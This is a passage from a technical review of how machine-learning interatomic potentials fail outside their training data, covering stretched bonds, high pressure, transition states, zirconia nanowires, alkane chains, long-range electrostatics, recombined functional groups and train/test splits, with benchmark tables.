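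A flaw remains beyond about 5.5 Å. The network receives one total charge and one total spin for the whole system. Once the atoms are too far apart to exchange messages, it applies these totals to each atom separately. The electrons in N₂ are all paired, so the model describes two nitrogen atoms with no unpaired electrons, whereas a real nitrogen atom has three. Training on more stretched bonds would not supply the missing information about how the spin divides between the atoms.

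A low average error can hide a spurious minimum. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) shows this by distorting a known two-atom curve in two ways. A broad, smooth distortion gave a mean energy error of 0.071 and kept the single well. A narrow dip gave an error of 0.0039, about 18 times smaller, but created a false minimum that could trap a simulation. *MLIP Arena* (2025) therefore scores the shape of such curves, sampled every 0.01 Å, for example by checking whether the energy rises steadily as the atoms move closer together. These checks don't need reference curves, which are hard to compute reliably with DFT.

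### High pressure

Pressure shortens many distances at once. A crystal under a pressure P settles at the structure with the lowest enthalpy,

H = E + PV

where V is the volume. At 150 GPa, slightly more than at the boundary between the Earth's mantle and core, an error of 1 Å³ per atom in the volume changes the PV term by 0.94 eV per atom. A small error in the repulsion can therefore become a large error in the enthalpy.

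Early universal models had trouble with changes of volume. *Systematic assessment of various universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Yu, Giantomassi and colleagues, 2024) tested four such models on 960 simple cubic crystals, most of which do not exist in nature. For a significant fraction of them, the models gave the wrong curve of energy against volume.

Loew, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Universal Machine Learning Potentials under Pressure*. They relaxed 190,000 materials with DFT at seven pressures from 0 to 150 GPa and compared eight universal models on a held-out 5% of them. Every model's energy error was higher at 150 GPa than at zero pressure. The error of the best model, eSEN, rose from 4.1 to 41.7 meV per atom, and M3GNet's rose from 34 to 347. ORB-v3 had the second-lowest error at zero pressure (4.7 meV) but only the fifth-lowest at 150 GPa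 (114 meV).

Loew and colleagues suggest that ORB-v3 declined because of its training data. Its developers had removed structures with randomly displaced atoms or rescaled volumes, because these led to unphysical curves for two-atom systems. This seems to have improved the model near equilibrium but made it worse under compression. MatterSim, whose training data included simulations at up to 1,000 GPa, had the smallest relative increase in energy error, from 11 to 77 meV. But eSEN, which was trained without explicit high-pressure data, remained more accurate at every pressure, so the architecture or the training method must also matter.

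Fine-tuning on compressed structures lowered MatterSim's error at 150 GPa from 77 to 31 meV, but raised it at zero pressure from 11 to 74 meV. The researchers attribute the increase to forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model had learned.

*Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (De Breuck, da Silva and colleagues, October 2026) extends the comparison to newer models. The researchers recomputed the test structures with the settings of MatPES, a recent DFT dataset, so that the labels would be consistent with the models. Five published models had enthalpy errors of 56 to 68 meV per atom at 25 GPa and 381 to 4,976 meV per atom at 150 GPa. The table also includes two versions of the researchers' own model, Tuga-FF. Both have the same architecture and pretraining, but only Tuga-FF-all's fine-tuning data included compressed crystals. Energies in the table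 are in meV per atom.

| Model | Mean error, ambient pressure | Mean error, 150 GPa | Median error, 150 GPa | Volume error, 150 GPa | Off by over 1 eV per atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuga-FF-all | 14 | 21 | 9 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Tuga-FF-3d | 14 | 69 | 43 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| MACE-MATPES-0 | 37 | 1,937 | 202 | 3.9% | 5% |
| TensorNet | 43 | 4,976 | 6,392 | 31% | 57% |
| CHGNet | 47 | 570 | 334 | 8.2% | 20% |
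| M3GNet | 50 | 381 | 261 | 5.0% | 15% |
| QET | 62 | 3,136 | 356 | 25% | 40% |

The repulsive walls in TensorNet and QET are too soft, so many of the crystals collapse under the applied pressure. MACE-MATPES-0 usually finds nearly the right volume but assigns the wrong energy to it, and a few relaxations that diverge numerically account for most of its mean error. Each relaxation started from a volume within about 2% of the right one, but at every pressure the five published models moved the volume further away on average.

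TensorNet, CHGNet, M3GNet and QET were trained on the same dataset, so the data cannot explain why their errors at 150 GPa differ by a factor of 13. As in the 3BPA experiments, models that are similar within the training range can differ greatly outside it. The training data can also change the direction of the error. Loew and colleagues tested an M3GNet trained on Materials Project structures, which predicted that compressed crystals would be larger than they are. The version trained on MatPES predicted sizes that were too small on average.

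De Breuck and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from gaps in the training data, not from the architecture. The two Tuga-FF versions are equally accurate at ambient pressure, and adding compressed crystals cut the error at 150 GPa by a factor of 3.3. However, Tuga-FF-3d, which was fine-tuned without those crystals, was already more than five times as accurate as the best published model. Its fine-tuning set was far larger than MatPES and its architecture was different, so the comparison can't separate the effects of data and architecture.

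### Transition states

A transition state is a saddle point of the energy surface. The forces on the atoms are all zero there, as at a minimum, but the energy falls in one direction and rises in all others. The size of the forces therefore cannot show that a transition state is unlike the training data. Schreiner, Bhowmik and colleagues (2022) found in *Transition1x* that structures along reaction paths are further from equilibrium than the randomly distorted molecules in an older dataset, ANI1x, but often have smaller forces.

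Chemists often use the nudged elastic band method to find a transition state. The method represents a path from reactants to products as a chain of structures, connects neighbouring structures with artificial springs, and moves the chain downhill in energy, at right angles to the path, until it lies along a valley. The reaction barrier is the energy difference between the reactants and the highest point on this path.

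Schreiner and colleagues ran this method with DFT on about 10,000 organic reactions and saved 9.6 million of the structures it visited, with their energies and forces. A companion study, *NeuralNEB* (Schreiner, Bhowmik and colleagues, 2022), trained the same message-passing network on three datasets and used it to search for the barriers of 500 held-out reactions. The table includes DFTB, a fast approximation to DFT, for comparison.

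| Training data or method | Mean barrier error (eV) | Searches that converged |
|---|---|---|
| QM9x: molecules near equilibrium | 3.4 | 23% |
| ANI1x: distorted molecules | 0.43 | 72% |
| Transition1x: reaction paths | 0.13 | 81% |
| DFTB, no training | 0.66 | 72% |
| DFT | reference | 84% |

The networks trained near equilibrium often failed before reaching the barrier. The true reactants and products were not minima on the learned surface, so they relaxed into different structures and the search connected the wrong molecules. In other cases, the path followed a low-energy route that does not exist on the true surface, and the predicted barrier was little more than the energy difference between reactants and products.

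The networks trained on ANI1x overestimated the barriers by 0.16 eV on average, the opposite of softening. Schreiner and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which included distorted molecules but not the low-energy valleys that connect one molecule to another. Correcting for the average offset reduced the networks' error only from 0.43 to 0.40 eV, so here too most of the error was not systematic. The result for Transition1x partly reflects interpolation, because the product of one reaction can be the reactant of another, and one of those reactions can be in the training set while the other is in the test set.

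Training on Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives of the energy, may help where reaction data are missing. *Does Hessian Data Improve the Performance of Machine Learning Potentials?* (2025) reports that, in a test on one hydrogen transfer, a model trained on energies, forces and Hessians found a stable path, while models trained only on energies and forces never did.

A more demanding test is whether a model reproduces all the minima and transition states of a molecule. In *Global properties of the energy landscape*, Cărare, Thiemann and colleagues (2025) used DFT to find 28 minima and 67 transition states across six small molecules, including ethanol and aspirin. They then repeated the search with learned potentials, some general and some trained on simulations of each molecule at 500 K. Every model missed more than half of the transition states.

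The models also produced false minima in which atoms had formed or broken bonds, although each step of the search only rotated parts of the molecule. A semi-empirical method, which simplifies the quantum mechanics instead of learning from data, produced no false minima. When Cărare and colleagues added structures from the DFT paths to the training data, the specialised models found more of the real transition states, and one predicted reaction time improved by a factor of up to a million, but the number of false minima increased. The missing structures were in a part of the surface that the simulations at 500 K had not covered, even though those simulations had reached higher energies than the paths do.

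### From bulk crystals to nanowires

*Cross-Geometry Transferability Assessment of Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zanineli, Focassio and Schleder, August 2026) presents a test in which the elements stay the same and only the shape changes. When two joined grains of zirconia (ZrO₂) move apart under an electron microscope, the neck between them thins into a wire a few atoms wide. The researchers computed DFT energies and forces for bulk crystals, slabs, particles, necks and wires, and tested 26 pretrained models on them without further training.

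They removed structures with any force above 3 eV/Å, so the test leaves out the most extreme distortions. To avoid penalising models for different energy conventions, they fitted one constant offset per element before computing energy errors. Forces needed no such correction. The table gives the RMSE for the five models with the lowest force errors and for some others that appeared in earlier tests.

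| Rank by force | Model | Force error (meV/Å) | Energy error (meV/atom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ORB-v3 | 197 | 31 |
| 2 | SevenNet-Omni | 228 | 37 |
| 3 | PET-OAM-XL | 241 | 30 |
| 4 | NequIP-OAM-L | 257 | 25 |
| 5 | TACE-v1-OAM-M | 270 | 29 |
| 19 | MatterSim-v1 | 442 | 41 |
| 23 | CHGNet | 486 | 55 |
| 24 | MACE-MP-0 | 509 | 45 |
| 25 | M3GNet | 601 | 52 |
| 26 | GRACE-2L-MP | 732 | 176 |

The study's main text gives ORB-v3 an energy error of 6 meV per atom, but its full table lists 31, which would rank the model fifth on energy instead of first. The 2023 models rank near the bottom, so newer ones have improved, but even the lowest force error is above the usual targets for reliable simulations. Zanineli and colleagues found that ORB-v3 and MACE-MP-0 were both more accurate on bulk crystals than on most other shapes, and that their force errors were largest in the necks.

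ORB-v3 had the most accurate forces, but its surface energies were less accurate than those of MACE-MP-0. Both models underestimated the energies of all 11 zirconia surfaces, as the softened models of 2024 had done for other materials. The average error was 16% for MACE-MP-0 and 66% for ORB-v3. For one surface, DFT gives 8.2 J/m², MACE-MP-0 gives 6.8 and ORB-v3 gives 2.2. ORB-v3 may do worse because this version predicts forces directly instead of deriving them from the energy, so its forces can be accurate even when its energies are not.

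Fine-tuning on one shape often made the models worse on others, while fine-tuning on a mixture of all five reduced the differences in error between shapes. The mixture also lowered the average surface-energy error to 3% for MACE and 6% for ORB, although most of these surfaces were in the training data. However, the error in the bulk crystal's vibrational frequencies rose from 0.8 to 1.7 THz for MACE and from 0.5 to 3.1 THz for ORB. Only 67 of the 9,331 training structures were bulk crystals.

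## What happens with larger molecules and new combinations of familiar parts?

If a larger molecule consists of the same pieces as the training molecules, all its local environments may be familiar, whereas a stretched bond or a compressed crystal puts atoms into surroundings that the training data lack.

Alkanes are the simplest case. They are chains of n carbon atoms with hydrogen on all the remaining bonds, giving the formula CₙH₂ₙ₊₂. In a stretched-out chain, a carbon's third neighbour along the chain is 3.9 Å away and its fourth is 5.1 Å away, so a 5 Å cutoff includes three carbons on each side. Heptane has seven carbons. The middle one has all six neighbours, and the other six have the same incomplete sets as the carbons near the ends of any longer chain. In a chain of 514 carbons, 508 have the full set. For a strictly local model with this cutoff, the long chain is therefore mostly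 one environment repeated 508 times, apart from twists in the chain and contacts with other molecules.

In an early large-scale demonstration, *ANI-1* (Smith, Isayev and Roitberg, 2016) trained a local neural network on most of 17.2 million structures of about 58,000 organic molecules with up to eight heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen). Its RMSE was 1.3 kcal/mol on held-out structures of these molecules and 1.9 kcal/mol on 134 molecules with ten heavy atoms. For comparison, the paper also trained a network on the Coulomb matrix, a table with one entry for each pair of atoms in the molecule and zeros in the unused places. This network's error on the larger molecules was 493.7 kcal/mol. Larger molecules fill entries that were zero throughout training, so training never adjusted the weights applied to those entries.

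### Alkanes from one to twelve carbons

In *Extrapolation of Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Organic and Polymeric Systems*, Hooven, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how short the training molecules can be for a model to still work on longer ones. They simulated the eight alkanes from methane to octane at 300 K, each as a fluid of 64 molecules at its experimental density. For each alkane, they picked 10,000 varied structures for training and 1,000 random ones for testing. After computing the labels with DFTB, a fast approximation to DFT, they trained a separate MACE model on each alkane and tested it on all eight.

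Excluding methane, models trained on alkanes shorter than butane had force errors of 20 to 30 meV/Å on other chain lengths. Training on butane, which has four carbons, reduced the errors to 3 to 6 meV/Å. Butane is the shortest alkane with a dihedral angle along its carbon chain, so shorter alkanes provide no examples of how the energy changes when the chain twists. Training on longer alkanes reduced the errors further up to hexane, after which they levelled off.

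To explain the levelling off, Hooven and colleagues compared the atomic environments in the training sets using SOAP descriptors that reach 10 Å, the same distance as MACE with two rounds of messages. As the chains grew, the environments of the CH₃ groups at the ends stopped changing at butane, those of the hydrogens at pentane, and those of the CH₂ groups in the middle at hexane. No carbon in hexane has a complete set of neighbours out to 10 Å, or even to 5 Å, because the chain is too short, so the outermost carbons must have little influence on the forces in an alkane.

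The pattern continued in longer chains. On decane and dodecane, which have 10 and 12 carbons, the force error was about 30 meV/Å after training on propane, 5 to 6 after training on butane, and 1.5 to 2 after training on hexane, heptane or octane.

Errors were larger for molecules with other shapes. Hooven and colleagues also tested cyclohexane, a ring, and two branched alkanes, 4-propylheptane and 3,3-diethylpentane. All three contain only carbon and hydrogen joined by single bonds, but the errors levelled off at 6 to 10 meV/Å. In the branched molecules, the largest errors were at carbons bonded to three or four other carbons, which no linear alkane has. In the ring, CH₂ groups lie 2 to 3 Å from each other in arrangements that are rare in octane. Dodecane has twice as many carbons as cyclohexane but is closer to the training data.

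*First-Principles Atomistic Structure and Dynamics of Polyethylene During High-Pressure Radical Polymerization* (2026) applies the same approach to chains of real polymer length. The researchers trained a short-range potential on short chains, then used it to simulate 512 molecules at a time for a nanosecond, with up to 514 carbons per chain. They used disagreement among separately trained models as a proxy for accuracy, and it barely depended on chain length. This is indirect evidence, because models with the same cutoff can agree while all missing the same long-range interaction. Polyethylene has little charge separation, so that risk is small here.

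Many polymers have more varied chemistry than polyethylene. *The Open Polymers 2026 (OPoly26) Dataset and Evaluations* (2025) reports that a model trained on both the OMol25 molecules and 6.35 million calculations on pieces cut from simulated polymers was more accurate for polymers than one trained on OMol25 alone. The largest gains were for reacting configurations in dense materials. OMol25 evidently did not cover polymers completely, despite its size.

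### Energy offsets

In the alkane study, no model predicted the energy of any other alkane to within 1 meV per atom, even where its forces were excellent. Most of the error was a constant offset. For the models trained on butane to octane, this offset was almost exactly proportional to the difference between the training and test molecules in the fraction of atoms that are carbon (correlation 0.9997).

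Hooven and colleagues found that the energies of isolated atoms could not explain the offset, because they would produce a much larger one. A likely explanation is that a single alkane doesn't determine how to divide the energy between carbon and hydrogen. Hexane has 6 carbons and 14 hydrogens. Raise the predicted energy of every carbon by 0.7 eV and lower that of every hydrogen by 0.3 eV, and the total changes by

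6 × 0.7 − 14 × 0.3 = 0.

The fit to hexane is as good as before. For octane, with 8 carbons and 18 hydrogens, the change is

8 × 0.7 − 18 × 0.3 = 0.2 eV,

or 7.7 meV per atom. In general, for a given training alkane, this change per atom is exactly proportional to the difference in composition. It has no effect on the forces, because it doesn't depend on the positions of the atoms. Training on two alkanes of different lengths would remove the ambiguity. Hooven and colleagues corrected the offset with a straight line fitted to the composition, which improved many of the energies but left some errors. They attribute these to the different shapes that longer molecules take.

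Training on several sizes doesn't always remove a constant offset. *Transferability of machine learning potentials* (Schran, Brieuc and Marx, 2021) tested a neural-network potential on a cluster of six water molecules with an extra proton. The potential had been trained on such clusters with one to four water molecules. Its energy errors were about ten times larger on the six-molecule cluster than on the four-molecule one. Most of the error was again a constant, about 0.3 kJ/mol (3 meV) per atom, or 59 meV for the whole cluster of 19 atoms. Subtracting this constant cut the error to about a third, and the corrected energies followed the reference almost perfectly along a short stretch of simulation.

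In every structure of the larger cluster, some descriptor entries lay outside the range of the training data, but all the simulations up to 100 K were stable. In 2 of 12 simulations at 200 to 300 K, the molecules rearranged into a strained ring of four and the predictions became unphysical. On a map of the two leading principal components, the atoms of these rings lay outside the training data and those of the stable clusters lay inside. When Schran and colleagues trained the network only on the four-molecule clusters, which are closest in size to the target, the simulations failed at every temperature. The smaller training clusters evidently contained arrangements that the four-molecule clusters lacked.

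Even a tiny offset per atom matters in a large system. If a model makes the same error e for each of N atoms, the total error is

N × e,

whereas independent random errors of typical size e would add up to only √N × e. The longest polyethylene chain, C₅₁₄H₁₀₂₉, has 1,543 atoms. With e = 1 meV, the total error is 1.5 eV in the first case and 0.04 eV in the second. A constant error cancels when only shapes of the same molecule are compared, but suppose that the error differs by just 0.1 meV per atom between the stretched and the folded chain. The difference is then 0.15 eV, enough to change their relative probability at 300 K by a factor of nearly 400.

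A total energy can also hide errors in the weak attraction between molecules, which determines much of how a liquid or polymer behaves. Hooven and colleagues isolated this attraction by subtracting the energies of the separate molecules from the energy of the liquid, then fitted the difference with ridge regression on SOAP descriptors. Only 3 of the 56 tests on a different alkane had an error within 1 meV per atom. The descriptors give most weight to nearby atoms, which usually belong to the same molecule. When the researchers also subtracted the descriptors of the isolated molecules, leaving mainly the contacts between molecules, many more tests came within this limit.

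### Interactions beyond the cutoff

In alkanes, distant atoms have little effect on each other, but electric charges act over much longer distances. Two opposite unit charges 12 Å apart in a vacuum attract each other with an energy of 14.4/12 = 1.2 eV. A model with a reach of 10 Å leaves out this interaction.

Parker, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) show in *False Metallization in Short-Ranged Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* how such an omission can go unnoticed in small systems. They compared ordinary MACE with a version that assigns charges to the atoms and adds the electrostatic energy between them. For a layer of water above copper, the two models had similar validation errors and predicted nearly the same water density at every height.

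The two models differed in the total dipole of the water. Each water molecule has a positive and a negative side. When many molecules point the same way, they create a voltage across the layer. This raises the electrostatic energy, which normally limits the alignment. The short-range model omits this energy beyond its cutoff distance, so the dipoles of distant molecules vary independently, and the variance of their sum grows in proportion to the number of molecules. The two models had similar fluctuations in slabs of water about 15 Å thick, but in thicker slabs the fluctuations kept growing in the short-range model and levelled off in the other model.

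In one structure from the copper simulation, the dipole corresponds to almost 8 volts across the water. In DFT calculations on such structures, electrons could flow from one side of the water to the other, as in a metal. This happened in about 26% of the structures from the short-range simulation and in a negligible share of those from a simulation driven directly by DFT.

Parker and colleagues tried to fix the short-range model by adding more rounds of message passing and training structures with unusual dipoles. Together, these changes brought its results close to those of the DFT simulation. But a small long-range model trained on the original data did better, and the modified short-range model failed again with a thicker water layer. A short-range model with a longer reach still fails, but only in larger systems.

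### Long-range corrections and unfamiliar structures

Sanocki and Zavadlav (2025), in *Generalization of Long-Range Machine Learning Potentials in Complex Chemical Spaces*, asked whether long-range terms also help with unfamiliar chemistry. They mainly studied metal–organic frameworks, porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms or clusters. They split QMOF, a database of about 20,000 frameworks, into training and test sets in four ways. The first split was random, and the second put structures of up to 100 atoms in the training set and larger ones in the test set. The last two used averaged SOAP descriptors, one to keep whole clusters of similar structures out of training and the other to make the test set as different as possible from the training set.

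They added two corrections to MACE and to Allegro, a strictly local network. CELLI predicts how strongly each atom attracts electrons and then finds the charges Qᵢ that minimise

Σᵢ (χᵢQᵢ + ½JᵢQᵢ²) + the electrostatic energy between all the charges,

with the total charge fixed. Here χᵢ is the electronegativity of atom i, and Jᵢ measures its resistance to gaining or losing charge. Charge can thus move between distant parts of a structure. The other correction, Euclidean fast attention (EFA), passes learned information between all atoms without assuming a law of physics.

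On the random division, the corrections clearly helped Allegro but changed MACE's error by no more than the noise. On the most dissimilar test set, they helped both models. Only the models with CELLI did well on all three non-random divisions. Giving MACE two more rounds of messages, rather than the corrections, more than doubled its error on both SOAP-based divisions. Sanocki and Zavadlav suggest that a short-range model distorts its local energies to make up for the missing long-range part, and that this compensation fails on new structures.

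The gain may not come entirely from the physics. On QMOF, CELLI also trained on reference charges, which the uncorrected models did not receive. No reference charges were available for ODAC25, another framework dataset, and there CELLI predicted charges near zero for most atoms and did not improve the results. Latent Ewald summation, a method designed to infer charges from energies and forces alone, had the same problem. Sanocki and Zavadlav, who helped develop CELLI, recommend it only where reference charges exist.

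### Recombined functional groups

Larger molecules often contain new combinations of functional groups, small sets of atoms that give a molecule its characteristic chemistry. *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Nourollah, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) introduces GMD, a benchmark that tests models on such combinations. It has five tasks and uses 118 small molecules, each with about 2,000 DFT-labelled structures from simulations at 300 K. The functional groups are hydroxyl (–OH), carbonyl (C=O), carboxyl (–COOH, with a hydroxyl and a carbonyl on the same carbon) and amine (–NH₂).

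| Task | Examples of training molecules | Examples of test molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Chain extension | butane | nonane |
| Fusion | pentan-1-ol (one hydroxyl) and pentanal (one carbonyl) | pentanoic acid (one carboxyl) |
| Duplication | pentanoic acid (one carboxyl) | pentanedioic acid (two carboxyls) |
| Combination | pentane-1,5-diamine (two amines) and pentanedioic acid (two carboxyls) | 5-aminopentanoic acid (one of each) |
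| Fission | pentanoic acid (one carboxyl) | pentan-1-ol (one hydroxyl) and pentanal (one carbonyl) |

Nourollah and colleagues trained eight networks from scratch, including MACE, NequIP, SchNet and EquiformerV2. They also fine-tuned three sizes of the foundation model MACE-MP-0 and the small version of UMA, adjusting all their parameters. They mainly measured the mean absolute errors in the forces and in the total energy. The table gives force errors in meV/Å for four of the models, with the in-distribution error before each arrow and the error on the new molecules after it.

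| Task | MACE, from scratch | EquiformerV2, from scratch | MACE-MP-0 large, fine-tuned | UMA small, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain extension | 3.4 → 6.1 | 1.5 → 4.0 | 5.2 → 8.9 | 20.1 → 18.8 |
| Fusion | 4.7 → 88.9 | 8.2 → 138.5 | 9.8 → 64.8 | 15.0 → 65.9 |
| Duplication | 4.9 → 39.0 | 7.9 → 54.4 | 8.4 → 32.0 | 98.6 → 115.7 |
| Combination | 5.3 → 13.3 | 6.6 → 15.8 | 10.2 → 19.6 | 21.5 → 22.2 |
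| Fission | 4.9 → 188.6 | 7.9 → 81.7 | 8.4 → 74.8 | 98.6 → 118.2 |

For most models, training on alkanes of 2 to 6 carbons and testing on alkanes of 7 to 13 confirms the results of Hooven and colleagues. MACE also predicted the energies well, with an average error of 8.7 meV per molecule. Its training set contained five chain lengths, enough to determine how the energy is divided between carbon and hydrogen.

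Two networks failed on the longer chains. SchNet's force error rose from 35 to 1,684 meV/Å, and DimeNet++'s rose from 3 to 1,412 meV/Å. SchNet's cutoff was 11.5 Å, longer than any of the training molecules, so its input for the longer chains included pairs of atoms at distances that never occurred in training. The Coulomb matrix failed in a similar way, but the new distances can't be the whole explanation, because EquiformerV2 did well with a cutoff of 11.1 Å.

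In a variant of this task, the training data covered every chain length, but some lengths only as alcohols (molecules with a hydroxyl group) and the others only as carboxylic acids. The test data had each length in the other family. Every model except SchNet did well on this test, including DimeNet++. A model can therefore apply what it has learned about chain length in one family of molecules to another.

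MACE's force error rose by a factor of 19 on fusion, 8 on duplication and 38 on fission. NequIP did much worse on fission, where its error rose from 29 to 7,026 meV/Å. UMA had small gaps between in-distribution and out-of-distribution error, but they don't indicate success, because its in-distribution error on duplication and fission was already 20 times that of MACE.

### Hundreds of electronvolts

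The energy errors grew even more. For MACE, they rose from 3 or 4 meV to 0.97 eV on fusion, 2.6 eV on duplication and 1.5 eV on fission. UMA's errors were 823 eV on duplication and 412 eV on fission, and SchNet's were 3,929 and 1,936 eV, all far larger than any chemical effect in such molecules.

The ambiguity in the alkane energies probably explains these numbers. The training molecules for duplication and fission are carboxylic acids with one carboxyl group, and they have the formula CₙH₂ₙO₂. Add 2c to the energy of every carbon and subtract c from that of every hydrogen, and the total stays the same, whatever the value of c:

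2c × n − c × 2n = 0.

Training on several chain lengths doesn't help here, because the acids always have twice as many hydrogens as carbons. The molecules in the duplication test have two fewer hydrogens than this ratio would give, so their energies change by 2c. In the fission test, the alcohols have two more hydrogens than the ratio would give, so their energies change by −2c. Aldehydes such as pentanal have the same ratio as the acids, so their energies don't change. With equal numbers of alcohols and aldehydes, the average error on fission should be half that on duplication.

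The results match this prediction closely. The ratio of the two errors is between 1.99 and 2.04 for UMA, SchNet, PaiNN, GemNet and eSCN, and 1.8 for NequIP. Nourollah and colleagues conclude that the gap is a genuine failure of composition because it remains when they divide the energy by the number of atoms, but this division doesn't remove the ambiguity. The largest energy errors on these two tasks are therefore weak evidence of whether a model has learned chemistry, and the forces are better evidence.

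### Where the force errors lie

Nourollah and colleagues broke down the force errors by atom. In hexanoic acid, a test molecule for fusion, the errors were concentrated on the carboxyl group, while six models predicted the forces on the carbon chain well. On the worst atoms, the error in the force's magnitude was almost as large as the force itself, even when averaged over 200 structures.

According to the study, the models mostly get the direction of the forces right and their magnitude wrong. The study's average errors support this only in part. On fusion, MACE has an error of 0.089 eV/Å per force component, so the error vector must be at least √3 × 0.089 = 0.154 eV/Å long on average. The average error in magnitude is 0.097 eV/Å, less than two thirds of that, so the rest must come from direction. The study measures direction by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces,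 which stays close to 1 even for noticeable angles. If all forces were equally affected, MACE's average cosine of 0.968 would correspond to an angle of 15° and a sideways error of a quarter of the force. For NequIP on fission, however, nearly all of the error is in magnitude.

### Pretrained models

The fine-tuned foundation models had the lowest force errors on new molecules in the fusion, duplication and fission tests, while models trained from scratch did better on chain extension and combination. In the first three tests, the best fine-tuned model was only 8 to 27% more accurate than the best model trained from scratch. The small and medium versions of MACE-MP-0 did worse on fusion than MACE trained from scratch.

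The foundation models' pretraining data cover a far wider range of chemistry than the benchmark, so the benchmark's test molecules are not really new to them. Without fine-tuning, the medium version of MACE-MP-0 had force errors of 162 meV/Å on the training molecules for fusion and 139 on the test molecules. Fine-tuning reduced the training error to 16, but the test error stayed about the same, at 145. The gap between familiar and new molecules therefore arose during fine-tuning, which improved the model only on the molecules it trained on. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. For the small version, the fusion error on new molecules was 112 meV/Å after 110 passes through the data and 125 after 2,000.

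### Composition or new surroundings?

Nourollah and colleagues conclude that current models do not learn the compositional structure of chemistry. They argue that the training data contain every component of each test molecule, so a model that had learned how the components combine should succeed.

This is doubtful for fusion. A carboxyl group is more than a hydroxyl next to a carbonyl, because the two share electrons and change each other's bonds. Measured heats of formation indicate the rough size of this effect. Converting ethanol and acetaldehyde into acetic acid and ethane, which moves the hydroxyl group onto the carbonyl carbon, releases about 1.2 eV. A model that added up the two groups would miss this energy. The errors on fusion were about as large, at 0.97 eV for MACE and 1.06 eV for the large MACE-MP-0. No training molecule contains this arrangement, so the models had no direct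 information about the effect.

The researchers concede a similar point about fission, since the hydroxyl and carbonyl groups in the test molecules differ physically from those inside a carboxyl group. Combination is a better test of rearranging familiar parts because its test molecules have an amine at one end and a carboxyl group at the other, and both groups occur in the training data with similar surroundings. The force errors of MACE and EquiformerV2 rose only about 2.5-fold on these molecules.

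In another experiment, the researchers added amines and amides to the training data for fusion. In an amide, a nitrogen atom sits next to a carbonyl, much as an oxygen atom does in a carboxylic acid, so amides give the models an example of how two groups fuse. The errors on the acids hardly changed. The models did not use the analogy, though a chemist might well have. But using it requires applying a rule about nitrogen to oxygen, and the training data don't show that the two behave alike in this position.

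Duplication best fits the researchers' interpretation, a failure of locality. A second carboxyl group at the far end of the chain leaves the nearest neighbours of the first one unchanged, yet MACE's force error rose eightfold, with errors on the oxygens of both groups. The failure might also have a physical cause. The chains are flexible, and in a vacuum their two ends can fold together and form a hydrogen bond, an attraction between the hydrogen of one group and an oxygen of the other. The training molecules have only one carboxyl group each, so they contain no such contacts. In the combination test, the training molecules do have a polar group at each end, and the errors were much smaller. Comparing the errors on stretched and folded molecules would show how much of the failure is due to these contacts.

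## Which tests reveal extrapolation, and which hide it?

The benchmark of recombined functional groups was in part a harder test than its researchers intended. More often, researchers make the reverse mistake and design a test that seems to require extrapolation but doesn't. Whether a test requires extrapolation depends largely on how they divide their data into training and test sets.

### Random splits

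The usual way to test a model is to shuffle all the structures and set some aside. With molecular dynamics data, many test structures are then almost copies of training structures. In *Benchmark of Machine Learning Force Fields for Semiconductor Simulations*, Kim, Na and colleagues simulated the melting and cooling of hafnium oxide, took a frame every 9 or 12 femtoseconds, and divided the frames at random into training, validation and test sets in the ratio 8:1:1. The chance that neither the frame before a test frame nor the one after it is in the training set is 0.2², or 4%, so about 96% of test frames have a training frame within 12 femtoseconds. In that time an oxygen atom typically moves less than 0.1 Å at 300 K. Even at 5,000 K, the temperature of the first melting stages, it moves only about 0.25 Å in 9 femtoseconds.

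The researchers also excluded two of their twelve starting structures from training, along with all the simulations run from them. All ten models had larger errors on these simulations than on the random test set, and the gap was especially large for Allegro and MACE.

Taking frames further apart in time removes the near-copies. Maxson, Soyemi and colleagues, in *MS25*, left at least 50 picoseconds between frames of a zeolite, a porous crystal of silicon and oxygen. For a reaction that breaks a C–H bond, they left as little as 10 femtoseconds and considered these frames uncorrelated too. This is doubtful, because a C–H bond takes about 11 femtoseconds to vibrate once and most other motions are slower. Wider spacing also can't add structures the simulation never visited. Models trained on one zeolite framework did not transfer reliably to frameworks with a different structure.

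A random split can miss whole regions of the energy surface. Cărare and colleagues found that models trained on simulations at 500 K had low errors on other frames from those simulations. Their accuracy was two orders of magnitude worse at the minima and transition states of the same small molecules. Random splits are still useful as a baseline, since an error on new structures is hard to interpret without the error on familiar ones.

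### Held-out elements and crystal structures

To make a test harder, researchers often keep a whole group out of training, such as all materials containing a certain element or all crystals of a certain type. For molecules, the group is often those that share a scaffold, meaning the rings and the links between them. Researchers can also train on older data and test on the newest.

In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024), Li, Rubungo and colleagues examined how hard such tests are. They used three databases of DFT calculations on crystals, JARVIS (76,000 entries), the Materials Project (146,000) and OQMD (about a million). For each task, they held out the materials that contain a certain element, or any element from a certain row or column of the periodic table, then trained on the rest and tested on the held-out materials. They also held out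 materials by crystal symmetry, using a certain space group, point group or crystal system. This gave more than 700 tasks, each with at least 200 test materials.

The models predicted a crystal's formation energy, its energy relative to the pure elements. Two of them, a random forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees. The others were GMP, a neural network with inputs based on the electron density; ALIGNN, a graph network; and LLM-Prop, a language model given a text description of the crystal. None of them predicted forces, so the results apply only indirectly to learned potentials.

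Most of the tasks were easy. Li and colleagues measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that always predicts the average of the test set, and negative for anything worse. When they left out one element at a time from the Materials Project, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for 85% of the elements, and XGBoost for 68%. Leaving out space groups was easier still, and ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for every one. Crystals with different symmetry can have nearly the same structure. For example, stretching a cubic crystal slightly along one axis makes it tetragonal, so a training set without cubic crystals still contains nearly cubic structures.

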